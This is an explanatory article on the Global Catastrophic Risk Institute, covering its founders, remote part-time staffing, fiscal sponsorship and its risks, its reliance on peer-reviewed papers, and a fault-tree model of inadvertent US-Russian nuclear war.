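# How a Small Remote Think Tank on Catastrophic Risk Works: The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 2011 to 2026

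## What the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small nonprofit think tank in the United States. It studies global catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of events large enough to significantly harm or destroy human civilization worldwide, such as nuclear war, a severe pandemic, extreme climate change or an artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011. It has no office, and its core team of staff, not counting advisors and outside collaborators, has never had more than five people. By the end of 2024, Baum was the only one left.

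### The founders and their aim

Baum and Barrett met through the Society for Risk Analysis, the main academic and professional society for the study of risk. Baum traces the idea for the institute to a conversation at the society's 2010 annual meeting in *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor*. The institute launched in late 2011, according to the Future of Life Institute, another organization in the field. Both founders had engineering backgrounds. Baum earned degrees in optics, applied mathematics and electrical engineering, then a doctorate in geography with a dissertation on the economics of climate change. Barrett was Director of Research until late 2024, when he left for a post in the US Department of Homeland Security.

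Baum told readers of Gizmodo Australia that risk analysis means estimating how probable various disasters are and how severe they would be, then using those estimates to find the best opportunities for reducing the danger. GCRI emphasizes the last step most. When Baum (2015) took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, he declined to rank the risks by size. He wrote that they interact too much to separate cleanly, and that a smaller risk may be easier to reduce than a larger one. Asteroid impacts are improbable, for example, but an astronomer may still do more good working on them than on anything else. On this view, people should rank the actions they could take rather than the risks.

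This is also the argument for studying all the risks together. For example, using nuclear explosives to deflect an asteroid might prevent a collision, but keeping them ready might also make violent conflict more likely. A 2019 paper that Baum (2026) lists among his earlier work weighs these two effects. A group that worked only on asteroids would have little reason to consider the risk of conflict.

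GCRI says its purpose is to connect scholarship with professional practice in government, industry and other sectors, so that solutions draw on good research and suit the people who would have to carry them out. Baum has explained this in practical terms, advising the forum to get to know the decision-makers, learn what they are willing and able to do, and look for ways to build risk reduction into decisions they already face.

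Researchers disagree about what counts as a global catastrophic risk. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives a common definition of it as the risk that a significant fraction of humanity dies or that well-being falls significantly worldwide. The paper distinguishes this from existential risk, which covers human extinction and outcomes of similar magnitude, such as a permanent global collapse. Some writers would count the Second World War as a global catastrophe, but GCRI mostly would not. Baum told the forum that the institute concentrates on catastrophes that could do major permanent harm, so its usage is close to what others call existential risk.

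### What kind of think tank it is

A think tank is an organization that does research to inform or influence public policy. *State of the Sector Report 2025* (Ulloa, Mendizabal and Terán, 2025) uses roughly this definition for its worldwide survey, but which organizations count is not clear-cut. Brookings' *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States* (2016) places more than half of all think tanks inside universities, while the directory behind the survey classes only 16 percent as university institutes, so the two are evidently counting different sets of organizations.

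It is easier to tell the main types of think tank apart than to define what counts as a think tank. The comparison below draws mostly on Brookings and treats accountability as a matter of who can direct the work.

| Type | Main income | Staff | Typical output | Who can steer the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research institute | Foundations, companies, individual donors | Scholars with academic credentials | Books and journal articles | Its researchers, with funders increasingly involved |
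| University center | Often the parent university, plus grants | Academics | Scholarly research | The university that governs it, and grant-makers |
| Contract research firm | Government agencies and other clients | Scholars with academic credentials | Reports for the client, sometimes unpublished | The client |
| Advocacy think tank | Donors, often tied to a particular interest | People from government, parties and interest groups | Short papers on current debates | Its leaders |

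GCRI is in the first row. The political scientist Kent Weaver called such places "universities without students", one of three models he described in *The Changing World of Think Tanks* (1989). The label fits GCRI better than most because its main product is journal articles.

Each type's advantages come with a drawback. A contract firm knows that its client wants an answer, but the client may dislike the one it gets. Brookings recounts a 1995 study of American aid to South Africa which concluded that the US Agency for International Development deferred too often to the governing party. The agency, which had sponsored the study, refused to release it until the researchers removed that conclusion. An advocacy think tank writes briefs that busy officials will read, but anyone outside its camp may ignore them. A scholarly institute's work looks credible but is long, late and full of qualifications.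 Weaver warned that mixing the models is hard too, which matters for an institute that wants to write like a university department and still change what governments do.

A university center can also benefit from its university's famous name, and the university may cover part of its costs. GCRI has no parent university. Legally, it is a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a registered charity that acts as its fiscal sponsor, receiving its donations and handling its accounts for a fee.

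Independence is also a matter of degree. Brookings calls an institution "autonomous and independent" only if it does not depend on any one donor or on government, and "quasi-independent" if a single donor supplies most of its money and has significant influence over its operations. A large institute can lose a donor, or disagree with one, and carry on. For a very small one, a single gift may be much of a year's income, so who funds it affects its freedom as well as its survival.

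GCRI has a very small staff for a think tank, but its budget is less unusual. Ulloa and colleagues put the median think tank at 17 staff, more than three times GCRI's peak. Sixty percent of the organizations in their directory operate on less than $500,000 a year, and about a third on less than $100,000. GCRI's choice of output is more distinctive. Most think tanks (77 percent) publish policy briefs, and nearly as many publish full-length reports, but only 49 percent publish academic articles.

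### The field in the early 2010s

GCRI entered a new and very small field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and a book he co-edited brought "global catastrophic risk" into use in 2008. Jehn and colleagues searched a large open catalog of scholarly works for the two phrases and found only about ten documents a year around 2010.

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a survey by the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, named only seven organizations that worked on such risks in general, including GCRI, and put their combined budgets at a few million dollars a year. The two largest, with about $1.1 million each, were Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which had the equivalent of 12 full-time employees, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on the technical side of artificial intelligence. The Centre for the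 Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge still had a single employee, whom it shared with the Oxford group. The astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn had started the Cambridge centre in 2012, according to Physics Today (2026).

These figures are rough. Open Philanthropy called its inquiry cursory and based it mainly on two conversations, one with a research associate of the Oxford institute and the other with Baum. The Oxford budget came from the research associate, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's came from a tax filing. The figures are still good enough to show that these two groups accounted for a large share of all the money. Both groups faced the usual funding pressures, and the Oxford institute's grants often shifted its work from its core agenda toward what the funders wanted.

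GiveWell's *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), the charity evaluator's notes from Baum's half of that inquiry, describes the gap that GCRI hoped to fill. Baum saw very little "crosscutting" research, which deals with strategic questions that span the risks, above all where to put limited money and effort. He said that nobody yet knew whether more of this research would be worthwhile, but that it was worth trying in order to find out.

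Some of his ideas were practical, such as larger grain stores, which would help after almost any disaster that ruined harvests. Governments would approve such preparations more readily if they also helped with hurricanes and droughts, which people already worry about. He also saw value in having a "champion" inside a department who would keep attention on the subject. A colleague of his had done this at the Department of Homeland Security until retiring.

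The same notes contain a reason for caution about the method. Baum and Barrett, with Kelly Hostetler, had modeled in detail the chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Their estimates for a given year ranged over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), partly because nobody knows how likely people are to respond to a false alarm. Baum knew of no credible estimate for the total risk from all catastrophes over the next decade or two. If careful work on one of the best-studied dangers leaves that much uncertainty, a comparison across all of them will often be imprecise. It may still show which facts would change a decision, though that helps a donor less than knowing where to send the next million dollars.

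Baum wrote on the forum in 2015 that a new institute was needed because he and Barrett had seen no existing one able to apply rigorous risk analysis across all the risks. He described the Oxford group as more philosophical, developing basic theory that GCRI could apply, though he admitted this was a simplification. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute did technical research of a kind GCRI did not do. He saw many parallels between GCRI's approach and that of the Cambridge center, and expected the differences to shrink once the center's first postdoctoral researchers arrived later that year.

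In the same session, Baum also attributed the gap to institutional funders, most of which ran programs on only one risk at a time. GCRI's subject seems to have been neglected partly because nobody had thought of it and partly because nobody would pay for it. Nearly a decade later, in GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), he still described a "siloed" environment that favored targeted work on specific risks, although he took full responsibility for the institute's small size and wrote that it could have done a lot differently.

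The research had grown substantially by then. Jehn and colleagues count more than 150 documents for 2023, though some mention the risks only in passing. They also recommend more work that connects the clusters of research, so the gap Baum described in 2013 had not closed.

### How it operates, and two open questions

GCRI's people live in different places and coordinate by phone and internet, according to Idealist's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, an entry in a directory of nonprofits. Baum joked in 2015 that a little steady funding kept the doors open, except that "we don't have any actual doors". GCRI publishes mainly peer-reviewed papers, which outside specialists examine before a journal accepts them, because Baum judges that the gains in quality, readership and reputation outweigh the extra effort and delay. Since 2019 it has run a yearly open call for anyone who wants advice or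 joint work, and the only requirement is a short email, according to GCRI's *Summary of the 2024 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2024). Its income is small and irregular, so one gift can make a large difference. GCRI announced $250,000 from the donor Gordon Irlam for its work on artificial intelligence in 2020, a year after he had given the same amount for the same subject.

Baum told the forum that "research isn't worth much unless the ideas actually go places". Citations and policy references can show where GCRI's ideas went. A citation is a mention of a publication in the reference list of another scholarly work. A policy reference is a mention in a document by a government, legislature, international body, standards body or think tank. Either may be made only in passing or in disagreement, and neither captures all of GCRI's influence. In 2015, Baum was proudest of GCRI's contacts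 with officials and diplomats concerned with nuclear weapons, and he thought much of the best of that work happened in private conversations, which leave no citation or policy reference.

Asking think tanks directly does not settle the matter either. In the survey by Ulloa and colleagues, 70 percent reported that they had contributed directly to a specific public policy in the past five years, so an institute's own claim of success does little to distinguish it. Of the organizational features the survey tested, only having a team for monitoring and evaluation was associated with a higher rate of reported contributions. Ulloa and colleagues allow that such teams may simply be better at spotting and reporting influence.

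One measure of how fragile an organization's funding is is its runway, the number of months it could continue on its reserves if no new money arrived. Short runways are common among think tanks. On Think Tanks' *2026 State of the Sector Report* (2026) found that 40 percent held less than three months of reserves and that more than half relied mostly or entirely on project grants, which make reserves hard to build. The 40 percent includes the 22 percent of the sector that had no reserves at all, according to On Think Tanks' *Reflections on the State of the Sector survey session*. In the English-speaking countries, though, 55 percent had more than six months of reserves, so a short runway is not the norm for an American institute. Money is also only part of GCRI's vulnerability. Baum, writing as the last member of the core team, disclosed in his letter in the 2024 annual report that disbanding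 had been one of the options.

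## 2011 to 2017: remote part-time staff under a fiscal sponsor

GCRI started small and probably paid nobody a living wage in its first year. Baum was still finishing his doctorate. *Curriculum Vitae* (Baum, 2025) lists a research post with Columbia University's Center for Research on Environmental Decisions from 2010 to 2012 and a sustainability course he taught at Pennsylvania State University until 2011. He also shared in a $121,000 National Science Foundation subcontract through the Columbia center. The first two grants he lists for GCRI totaled about $17,000.

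Some of his other affiliations lasted much longer. He was a research scientist at the Blue Marble Space Institute of Science from 2011 to 2018, and he held affiliate posts at the Columbia center and at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies until 2016. Titles like these often come with little or no pay, but they may have given a researcher from an unknown institute more credibility with journals and grant-makers.

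By March 2015, Baum was GCRI's only full-time worker. He told the Effective Altruism Forum that a few others did paid part-time work and that there was also a lot of "volunteering", much of it by university faculty and others who worked with GCRI as part of their day jobs. He had no figures for the hours. GCRI could not afford to hire, and he said that new money would mainly free up more hours of work. Three years later, GCRI still had the equivalent of only about 1.5 full-time workers, on a 2018 budget of around $140,000, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018 2019 updates*, a post on the same forum.

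### Who took part, and from where

Baum found many of his early colleagues at conferences or by chance, as he recalled in *Meet The Team Tuesdays*, a 2012 series of GCRI blog posts. He met Arden Rowell at a Society for Risk Analysis meeting after recognizing her name from a paper she had co-written as a law student. Jianhua Xu, a risk researcher in Beijing, approached him after a session he chaired in Sydney. Jacob Haqq-Misra had been a fellow graduate student. Tim Maher found the group through web searches. Grant Wilson, a recent law graduate, emailed to ask for career advice and later became deputy director.

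Most of these people had some other job or were still studying. The affiliates whom GCRI welcomed in one run of early announcements are typical:

| Person | Work or study elsewhere | Contribution to GCRI |
|---|---|---|
| Dave Denkenberger | Energy efficiency engineer at the company Ecova | Comparing risks, and ways to respond to them |
| Tuncay Alparslan | Assistant professor of mathematics and statistics at American University | Uncertainty, and comparing risks |
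| Caroline Zaw-Mon | Risk project manager at the University of Denver | Nuclear war |
| Kaitlin Butler | Research assistant at a climate risk consortium in the northeastern US | Environmental change, law and psychology |
| Steven Umbrello | Undergraduate at the University of Toronto Mississauga | Help on a variety of projects |

This way of working was cheap. GCRI paid no rent, which Baum said "really lowers costs". Xu could contribute from Beijing, so nobody had to pay for her to move or sponsor a visa. The biggest saving was probably on salaries, since contributors such as a professor at American University and an engineer at a private company were already paid by their employers.

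Part-time staff with other employers are hard to hold to a common plan. Asked in 2015 about his biggest mistake, Baum said GCRI had let itself get caught up in an "ad hoc, unfocused mix of projects". He did not blame the staffing, and the funding must have contributed too. The early grants in his CV paid for a survey of climate research services, studies of emerging technologies and of computer authentication failures for the US Department of Homeland Security, and an estimate of the probability and effects of nuclear war. Each project was reasonable, but together they don't appear to form a single research program.

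GCRI changed direction that year, when Baum announced that it would concentrate on in-house research built around a single "integrated assessment" of all the risks and the best ways to reduce them. He thought a budget of up to about $1 million a year would suit the project well. The GCRI grants in his CV for 2011 through 2017 total roughly $375,000, although he lists only the major ones.

Supervision took up some of the little full-time labor GCRI had. Baum identifies at least four co-authors on work published between 2013 and 2018 as his advisees, assistants or interns. Because staff worked remotely, somebody had to arrange a call to teach junior researchers much of what they could have picked up from colleagues in an office.

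Leadership continuity was also a problem. Wilson had been promoted to deputy director and was building the organization with Baum and Barrett, but GCRI later removed him from the leadership team when it overhauled its list of affiliates. That left the two founders and Robert de Neufville, the director of communications. Baum said the new list was more consistent with how GCRI was operating, so the old one had presumably made the institute look bigger than it was. Having a second employer can also force staff to choose between jobs, as in 2024, when Barrett's government job prevented him from continuing as director of research.

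GCRI's contact with officials depended partly on where its people lived. Baum lived in New York City, so he could spend time at the United Nations getting to know the diplomats and activists who worked on nuclear weapons. GCRI's expertise likewise depended on who worked with it. In 2015, Baum described biosecurity as the "big missing piece". He addressed the gap by bringing in a new affiliate, Gary Ackerman, who directed a division on unconventional weapons at the University of Maryland, and by taking a biosecurity fellowship himself.

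### How a donation reaches GCRI

GCRI was not a separate legal entity, so another organization had to receive its money and employ its staff. Its first fiscal sponsor was Blue Marble Space, the organization behind the early blog posts, whose work ranged from climate policy to contact with extraterrestrials. GCRI later moved to Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs (SEE), a charity in Calabasas, California, that has sponsored projects since 1994. When it announced the move, GCRI explained that a project may want a sponsor when it is too small to justify becoming a stand-alone organization.

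There are several kinds of fiscal sponsorship. GCRI's appears to be the comprehensive kind, which lawyers call Model A, in which the sponsor runs the project as one of its own programs. SEE's projects "are not separate organizations" but extensions of its mission, according to the Jackson School of International Studies' *Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs*, a profile from the University of Washington. The money moves like this:

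1. The donor gives to SEE. GCRI asks donors to make checks out to Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs and to write the institute's name in the memo line. SEE is a registered charity, so US donors can deduct the gift from their taxable income.
2. SEE keeps a percentage as its fee.
3. SEE credits the rest to GCRI in its accounts. This is a line in SEE's books and need not be a separate bank account.
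4. SEE pays GCRI's staff and bills out of that balance. Under comprehensive sponsorship the sponsor also carries the insurance and signs the grant agreements, as Nonprofit Brief's *Who Owns the Money in a Fiscally Sponsored Project?* (2026) explains.
5. SEE files one annual tax return, the Form 990, for itself and all its projects together.

SEE charges 6.5 percent of every donation, according to Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs*. Grantable's *SEE Fiscal Sponsorship Program*, a listing for grant-seekers, gives the same rate, which it calls one of the lowest in the industry, plus a one-time activation fee of $100. Neither listing comes from SEE, so a project should confirm the rate with SEE before budgeting on it. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) advises projects to weigh a sponsor's fee alongside its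 mission and administrative support.

Here is what a $100,000 grant leaves at that rate, with fees of 10 and 15 percent for comparison:

| Fee | Sponsor keeps | Project can spend | Grant needed to have $100,000 to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | $6,500 | $93,500 | $106,952 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $90,000 | $111,111 |
| 15% | $15,000 | $85,000 | $117,647 |

GCRI has to pay salaries, payroll taxes and travel from the amount in the third column. Even so, $6,500 is not much for bookkeeping, payroll, insurance and a tax return. Without a sponsor, an institute with 1.5 workers would have to spend some of their time on these jobs. The fee seems like good value for an organization of GCRI's size if the sponsor does the work well.

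### Who owns the money

Under the standard legal framework by the lawyer Gregory Colvin, quoted in Nonprofit Brief, "all funds raised are the property of the sponsor". The sponsor usually owns the project's other assets too while the relationship lasts. For a think tank, those could include its website and copyrights, so the agreement should specify who owns them.

The law can limit how SEE spends GCRI's money. If donors gave on the promise that their money would go to a particular project, SEE may have to treat it as a restricted fund, which it cannot legally spend on anything else. Without such a promise, recording the money under the project's name in SEE's accounts creates no legal restriction. This is a good reason to write GCRI's name on the check, and a better reason to have the sponsorship agreement state what the funds are for.

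If a sponsor breaks a restriction, the state attorney general can step in, but represents the public, not the project. The project's leaders may be able to sue under their contract, but even if their claim is good, the sponsor may have no money to pay it.

The agreement also sets what a project may take when it leaves. Established sponsors normally let the assets go with the project, but Nonprofit Brief advises treating this as a contractual promise rather than a property right. Legally, the old sponsor makes a grant to the new one, which must be able to accept charitable money for the same purposes. Some funders must consent before their unspent grants can move, and someone has to reassign or end each contract. A project needs to work this out before it gives notice. GCRI has separated from a sponsor once, when it left Blue Marble Space.

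A different arrangement, Model C, would have given GCRI more control. Under Model C, the project is a separate legal entity, and the sponsor passes charitable money to it as grants. The project owns the money it receives, subject to the grant's terms, but must do much of the administration that comprehensive sponsorship lets it avoid.

### What outsiders cannot see

GCRI does not file its own tax return because SEE files it. A donor or journalist would therefore find only SEE's combined figures, not the separate income, spending, reserves and executive pay that are usually available for a stand-alone charity. SEE had revenue of $94.6 million and a budget of $71.6 million in 2024, according to Impala's *Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs (SEE) Inc*, a profile in a database for fundraisers. GCRI's 2018 budget would be about 0.2 percent of SEE's 2024 budget, so GCRI could double in size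 or close without visibly changing SEE's return.

Outsiders must therefore piece together GCRI's finances from what GCRI and its funders publish. Baum's CV gives amounts, sources and years for individual grants, but it covers "select major items" and leaves out what GCRI spent. Some funders also publish details of their grants. The MacArthur Foundation's *Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, Inc*, for example, names the project that each of the foundation's grants to SEE supports. None of these sources shows how much GCRI has in reserve, so only GCRI and SEE know how long its money would last, unless one of them discloses it.

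A public tax return would cost GCRI thousands of dollars a year in accounting, which is a lot for a tiny institute, so the lack of one doesn't imply that GCRI is hiding anything. But donors who want to know how fragile the institute is have to ask GCRI directly.

### When sponsors fail

A sponsored project also risks its sponsor running out of money, as has happened to other projects. The International Humanities Center, a California charity, was sponsoring more than 200 projects for a 10 percent fee when it collapsed in the winter of 2011–12. Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) reported that about $1 million had disappeared. The projects themselves counted more than $890,000 owed to 45 of them, including $404,967 to the Afghan Women's Mission, which funded schools and a clinic for refugees in Pakistan. Peaceful Uprising, an environmental group in Salt Lake City, lost $80,000 and went from four paid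 staff to none.

The center had been in financial trouble for years. Its cash fell from $598,387 to $103 during 2009. Including savings and short-term investments, it had about $456,000 at the end of that year, but it was supposed to be holding $1.55 million for particular purposes. Its director maintained that all the money had gone to the projects and to keeping the center running. Spending it on the center was a large part of the problem, because money restricted to one project is not available for the sponsor's overheads. Nonprofit Quarterly thought the center had probably been paying old bills with new donations.

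Most of the projects noticed no problems until late 2011, when payments slowed and emails went unanswered. They could have looked up the center's tax returns, but many had chosen a sponsor because they lacked the time and skill to do accounts. Some hoped to move back to SEE afterwards.

The Federation of Neighborhood Centers in Philadelphia failed in a similar way in 2025. Its revenue grew from $774,000 in 2019 to $4.76 million in 2023, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A nonprofit thought it had $170,000 in the bank*, but its bookkeeping did not keep up. It let some groups draw checks for money they didn't have and covered the gap with other groups' money. Its balance statements were out of date or wrong. In August it missed payroll for Lil' Filmmakers, a youth media group that thought it had $170,000 in its account. The federation ended its sponsorship program on December 31.

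WHYY's *'We have to save ourselves'* reported that a financial review found 24 active groups had lost $426,081. A campaign by the affected groups puts the total at 62 organizations and $719,812. The federation's new chief executive accepted that the federation was to blame, but also cited grants that pay out only after the money is spent and an online donation platform that had withheld funds. Ones Up, a career program for young people that its director described as a roughly $800,000 organization, closed permanently.

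Lil' Filmmakers had been with the federation for nearly a decade and received monthly accounts, with no major problems until 2025. So a good history and regular statements are weak evidence that the money is there. An independent audit is better evidence because an outsider has checked the statements against bank records.

Brian Mittendorf, a professor of nonprofit accounting at Ohio State University, told the Inquirer that financial difficulties are much less frequent at fiscal sponsors, which usually have strong controls. But when a sponsor does fail, a project can lose its current grants and the reserves the sponsor holds at the same time, so those reserves offer little protection.

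### SEE's audits, and GCRI's status in 2026

The US government requires a special audit of organizations that spend large amounts of federal money. SEE's audits for 2023 and 2024 both reported material weaknesses in its controls, according to ProcurementExpress' *Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs, Inc*, a listing of federal audit records. A material weakness is a gap serious enough that a significant error or breach of the rules could go unnoticed. It does not mean that anyone lost or stole money.

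The listing has seven entries but only three distinct findings, because some entries repeat the same one. Two findings, one from 2023 and one from 2024, fall under the federal code for whether money went only to activities that the grant allowed. The auditors marked the 2024 finding as a repeat, so SEE had evidently not fixed the problem by then. The remaining finding, from 2023, has the code for "other". The codes identify the area of each weakness but not what went wrong.

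The audit findings concern SEE's handling of federal awards, on which it spent $2.74 million in 2024, or about 4 percent of its budget. The last federal grant to GCRI in Baum's CV ended in 2016, so GCRI's money was probably not involved. Nothing in the audit records shows that SEE has failed or that GCRI has lost anything. But if the same staff and systems handle private donations, similar weaknesses could affect those too, so GCRI or a donor could reasonably ask SEE what it has changed since.

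SEE was still operating as a sponsor in 2026, when the MacArthur Foundation gave it $50,000 for a climate and community fund in Chicago. In November 2025, GCRI still described itself as a project of SEE on its older website, but the newest annual report on that page was from 2023, so the text may have been equally old. GCRI probably remained with SEE in 2026, though this is not confirmed. Anyone planning to send a check can ask Baum first.

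## 2011 to 2019: peer-reviewed papers as the main output

GCRI had little money, one full-time worker and no laboratory, but it could still write academic papers, and these became its main product. Its *Publications* page lists 39 academic works dated 2013 to 2019, including 28 journal articles.

| Year | Journal articles | Book chapters and proceedings | Reports | All academic works | Popular articles |
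|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2013 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| 2014 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 2015 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| 2016 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2017 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 2018 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 2019 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 28 | 7 | 4 | 39 | 43 |

These counts leave out eight minor academic pieces, such as book and film reviews. GCRI wrote slightly more popular articles than academic works, but most of the articles were short pieces for outlets like the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and several retold an earlier GCRI paper.

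The yearly paper totals are a poor measure of how hard people worked. GCRI published only two papers in 2019, when it had more money than before. Journals take a long time to publish papers, so each year's total partly reflects work from earlier years.

Baum wrote or co-wrote 35 of the 39 works. His CV lists ten of those 35 as not peer reviewed, and most of the ten are book chapters and working papers.

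### The case for journals

Peer review is slower than publishing a blog post or policy brief, but Baum defended it in December 2019 in reply to a forum writer called Larks. In *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, one of a yearly series for donors, Larks had complained that peer review is very bad at dealing with poor research. Baum answered that good journals filter out bad or unoriginal work, sort papers by topic and improve them by asking for revisions. He granted that not all journals are good, but he found significantly better work inside peer review than outside it.

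Peer review is especially useful to an institute as small as GCRI because referees are specialists it could never have afforded to hire, and they normally work for free. In return, journals expect authors to referee other people's papers. Baum's CV records 23 such reviews in 2018, or about one every 16 days, and this work took up some of GCRI's scarce time.

Peer review is a little less reassuring when an author has an editorial role at the journal, as Baum did for five papers. Three of GCRI's six papers from 2015 appeared in a special issue of *Futures* that he co-edited. He has also been an associate editor of *AI & Society* since 2016, and the journal published his articles in 2017 and 2018. Journals normally have someone else handle an editor's own papers, and Baum lists all five as peer reviewed.

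Publishing in journals also gave GCRI standing. Baum said that the main audience for much research is other experts, who place significant weight on a journal's prestige. Officials may care about prestige too. In April 2014, he spoke about nuclear winter at an experts' meeting of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Two weeks later he gave a talk on the risk of accidental US-Russian war at a session alongside nuclear treaty talks in New York, and in December he spoke at a conference in Vienna hosted by the Austrian foreign ministry. The papers probably helped him get these invitations, as did the time he spent getting to know diplomats.

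A journal article should also outlast the institute that wrote it. *Science & Global Security* published GCRI's 2013 paper on nuclear war, and the journal's website has a record of the paper, an appendix and a Russian translation. These would have stayed online even if GCRI had disbanded in 2024.

### The case against

Journal publication is slow and can also limit access. Traditional journals charge readers, which shuts out people without a university library, while open-access journals typically charge authors hundreds to thousands of dollars. Larks thought it inefficient to lose readers so that a researcher could gain a little prestige. Baum liked open access but questioned whether the fees were always a good use of funds. A $2,000 fee would have taken more than 1 percent of GCRI's 2018 budget. GCRI often avoids the problem by posting a free preprint, the authors' own version of the article.

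Journals also limit how much an author can explain. The published 2013 paper differs significantly from its preprint because many details of the model went into a separate online supplement. Readers need both the paper and the supplement to check the numbers.

The most serious objection to a think tank relying on journal papers is that few officials read them. GCRI wrote plain-language summaries of its papers, but these leave out a lot. In *New Paper*, Baum called the 2013 paper very difficult to summarize because any figure he quoted might stick in readers' minds and seem more precise than it was. The non-technical summary therefore omits the probability, which a busy official would most want to know, and concludes only that the risk may still be significant.

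Sometimes GCRI could not afford to produce a journal article. According to *Adaptation to and Recovery from Global Catastrophe*, a GCRI page that collects early announcements, GCRI once tried to raise $8,000 from the public for a paper on treaties for emerging technologies. It raised $300, so Baum and Wilson wrote a web article instead.

### One paper from idea to print

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) studied how the United States or Russia might mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch what it believed was a counterattack.

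| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 October 2010 | Earliest date in the notes on which an author consulted a web page |
| 2011–2012 | Kelly Hostetler, a research assistant, reviews the literature to find figures for the model |
| 11 October 2012 | Barrett gives a practice talk to a small group that includes Martin Hellman of Stanford |
| Fall 2012 | Conference of the Project on Nuclear Issues at a Washington think tank, for which Barrett prepared the talk |
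| 2 December 2012 | Latest date in the notes on which an author consulted a web page |
| 8 January 2013 | Baum creates the page for the non-technical summary |
| June 2013 | The journal publishes the paper |
| 2016 | Barrett publishes a version for policy readers with the RAND Corporation |

The paper appeared in print about two years and eight months after an author read that first web page, which was before GCRI existed. The journal had probably accepted it by early January 2013, about five months before print. The research seems to have taken much longer than the publishing, and a policy brief based on the same model would have saved only part of the time.

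The practice talk was a useful extra check because Hellman, who heard it, was one of the people best placed to find mistakes. He had proposed applying this kind of risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, and the paper uses his estimates of how often crises occur.

Policy readers had to wait another three years for Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, to cover the subject for them.

### How the model works

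The method is a fault tree, which engineers use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. It starts with the disaster and works backward through everything that would have to go wrong. For a false alarm in the American system, the steps are roughly these:

1. A satellite or radar reports a possible missile launch, and operators confer about it. This happened between 43 and 255 times a year from 1977 to 1983.
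2. Another type of sensor seems to confirm the launch, and officers hold a more serious conference. This happened either twice a year or not at all.
3. Officers judge the threat credible and brief the president. There is no publicly known American case. The closest Russian equivalent came in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket looked like a possible submarine-launched missile.
4. The president orders a launch before the supposed attack arrives.

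The model multiplies the yearly rate of each type of alarm by the probability of every further step needed for war, then adds the results for the different routes. If the total rate is *x* per year, the probability of at least one such war in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*xt*).

In the model, leaders in a crisis might treat even a single unexplained alarm as an attack, so the time they have to decide matters a great deal. The probability that operators have still not explained an alarm after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*), where *y* is the average time they need, most likely about 3.5 minutes. Russian leaders who believed that land-based missiles were coming would have around 16 minutes to decide, and only about 1 percent of alarms would remain unexplained that long. American leaders facing an apparent submarine attack would have about 3.25 minutes, and about 40 percent of alarms would still be unexplained.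 Russian leaders facing an apparent submarine attack would have practically no time, so almost every alarm would be unexplained when they had to decide.

Barrett and colleagues therefore suggested keeping missile submarines farther from the other country's coast. In the main version of the model, the median risk of war fell from 0.9 percent a year to 0.5 percent if one country did this credibly, and to 0.3 percent if both did. Keeping both countries' forces at lower alert half the time cut the risk to 0.5 percent. They warned that either measure could create new risks. For example, a country might promise to keep its submarines away and then use them for a surprise attack.

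The overall estimates are much less useful:

| | Leaders might launch at any time | Leaders would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean yearly probability | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 percent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The weakest input is the probability that a leader would launch. For calm periods, the authors had only the Norwegian rocket, after which Russia did not launch. Their formula turns that one case into a range of probabilities averaging one-third. They had no cases for a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which averages one-half. These figures rest more on assumption than on evidence, and they probably push the estimates up. But the model leaves out many ways a war could start, so the true risk could be higher or lower.

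The authors checked their estimates against history. If 37 years pass without such a war, a yearly probability above about 8 percent can be rejected with 95 percent confidence. Their averages are well below that limit, but they acknowledged that many readers would find 8 percent too high for this to be much of a test.

Still, the project suited a small remote team. The data came from public documents, including a 1985 study from the Naval Postgraduate School and a senator's survey of security experts. The simulation ran 10,000 times in commercial software. The work was also easy to divide, because one person could design the tree while another looked for numbers to put in it, as Barrett and Hostetler did. But a team like this has to accept whatever governments release. The American false-alarm figures stop in 1983, and the military has released none since the mid-1980s.

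### The self-published reports of 2018

GCRI took a different route with its next big nuclear project, publishing two reports itself as working papers. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) covered 14 ways a nuclear war could begin, not just false alarms. A companion report by Baum and Barrett modeled the harm from a nuclear detonation through heat, blast, radiation, electromagnetic pulse and people's perceptions of the event.

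The Global Challenges Foundation sponsored the work. Baum's CV lists $55,000 from the foundation in 2015 for an initial study of the probability and impacts of nuclear war and a quarterly report on global risks. The probability report addressed policy makers because of the foundation's specifications and because, Baum said, policy makers are the most important audience for work on nuclear weapons.

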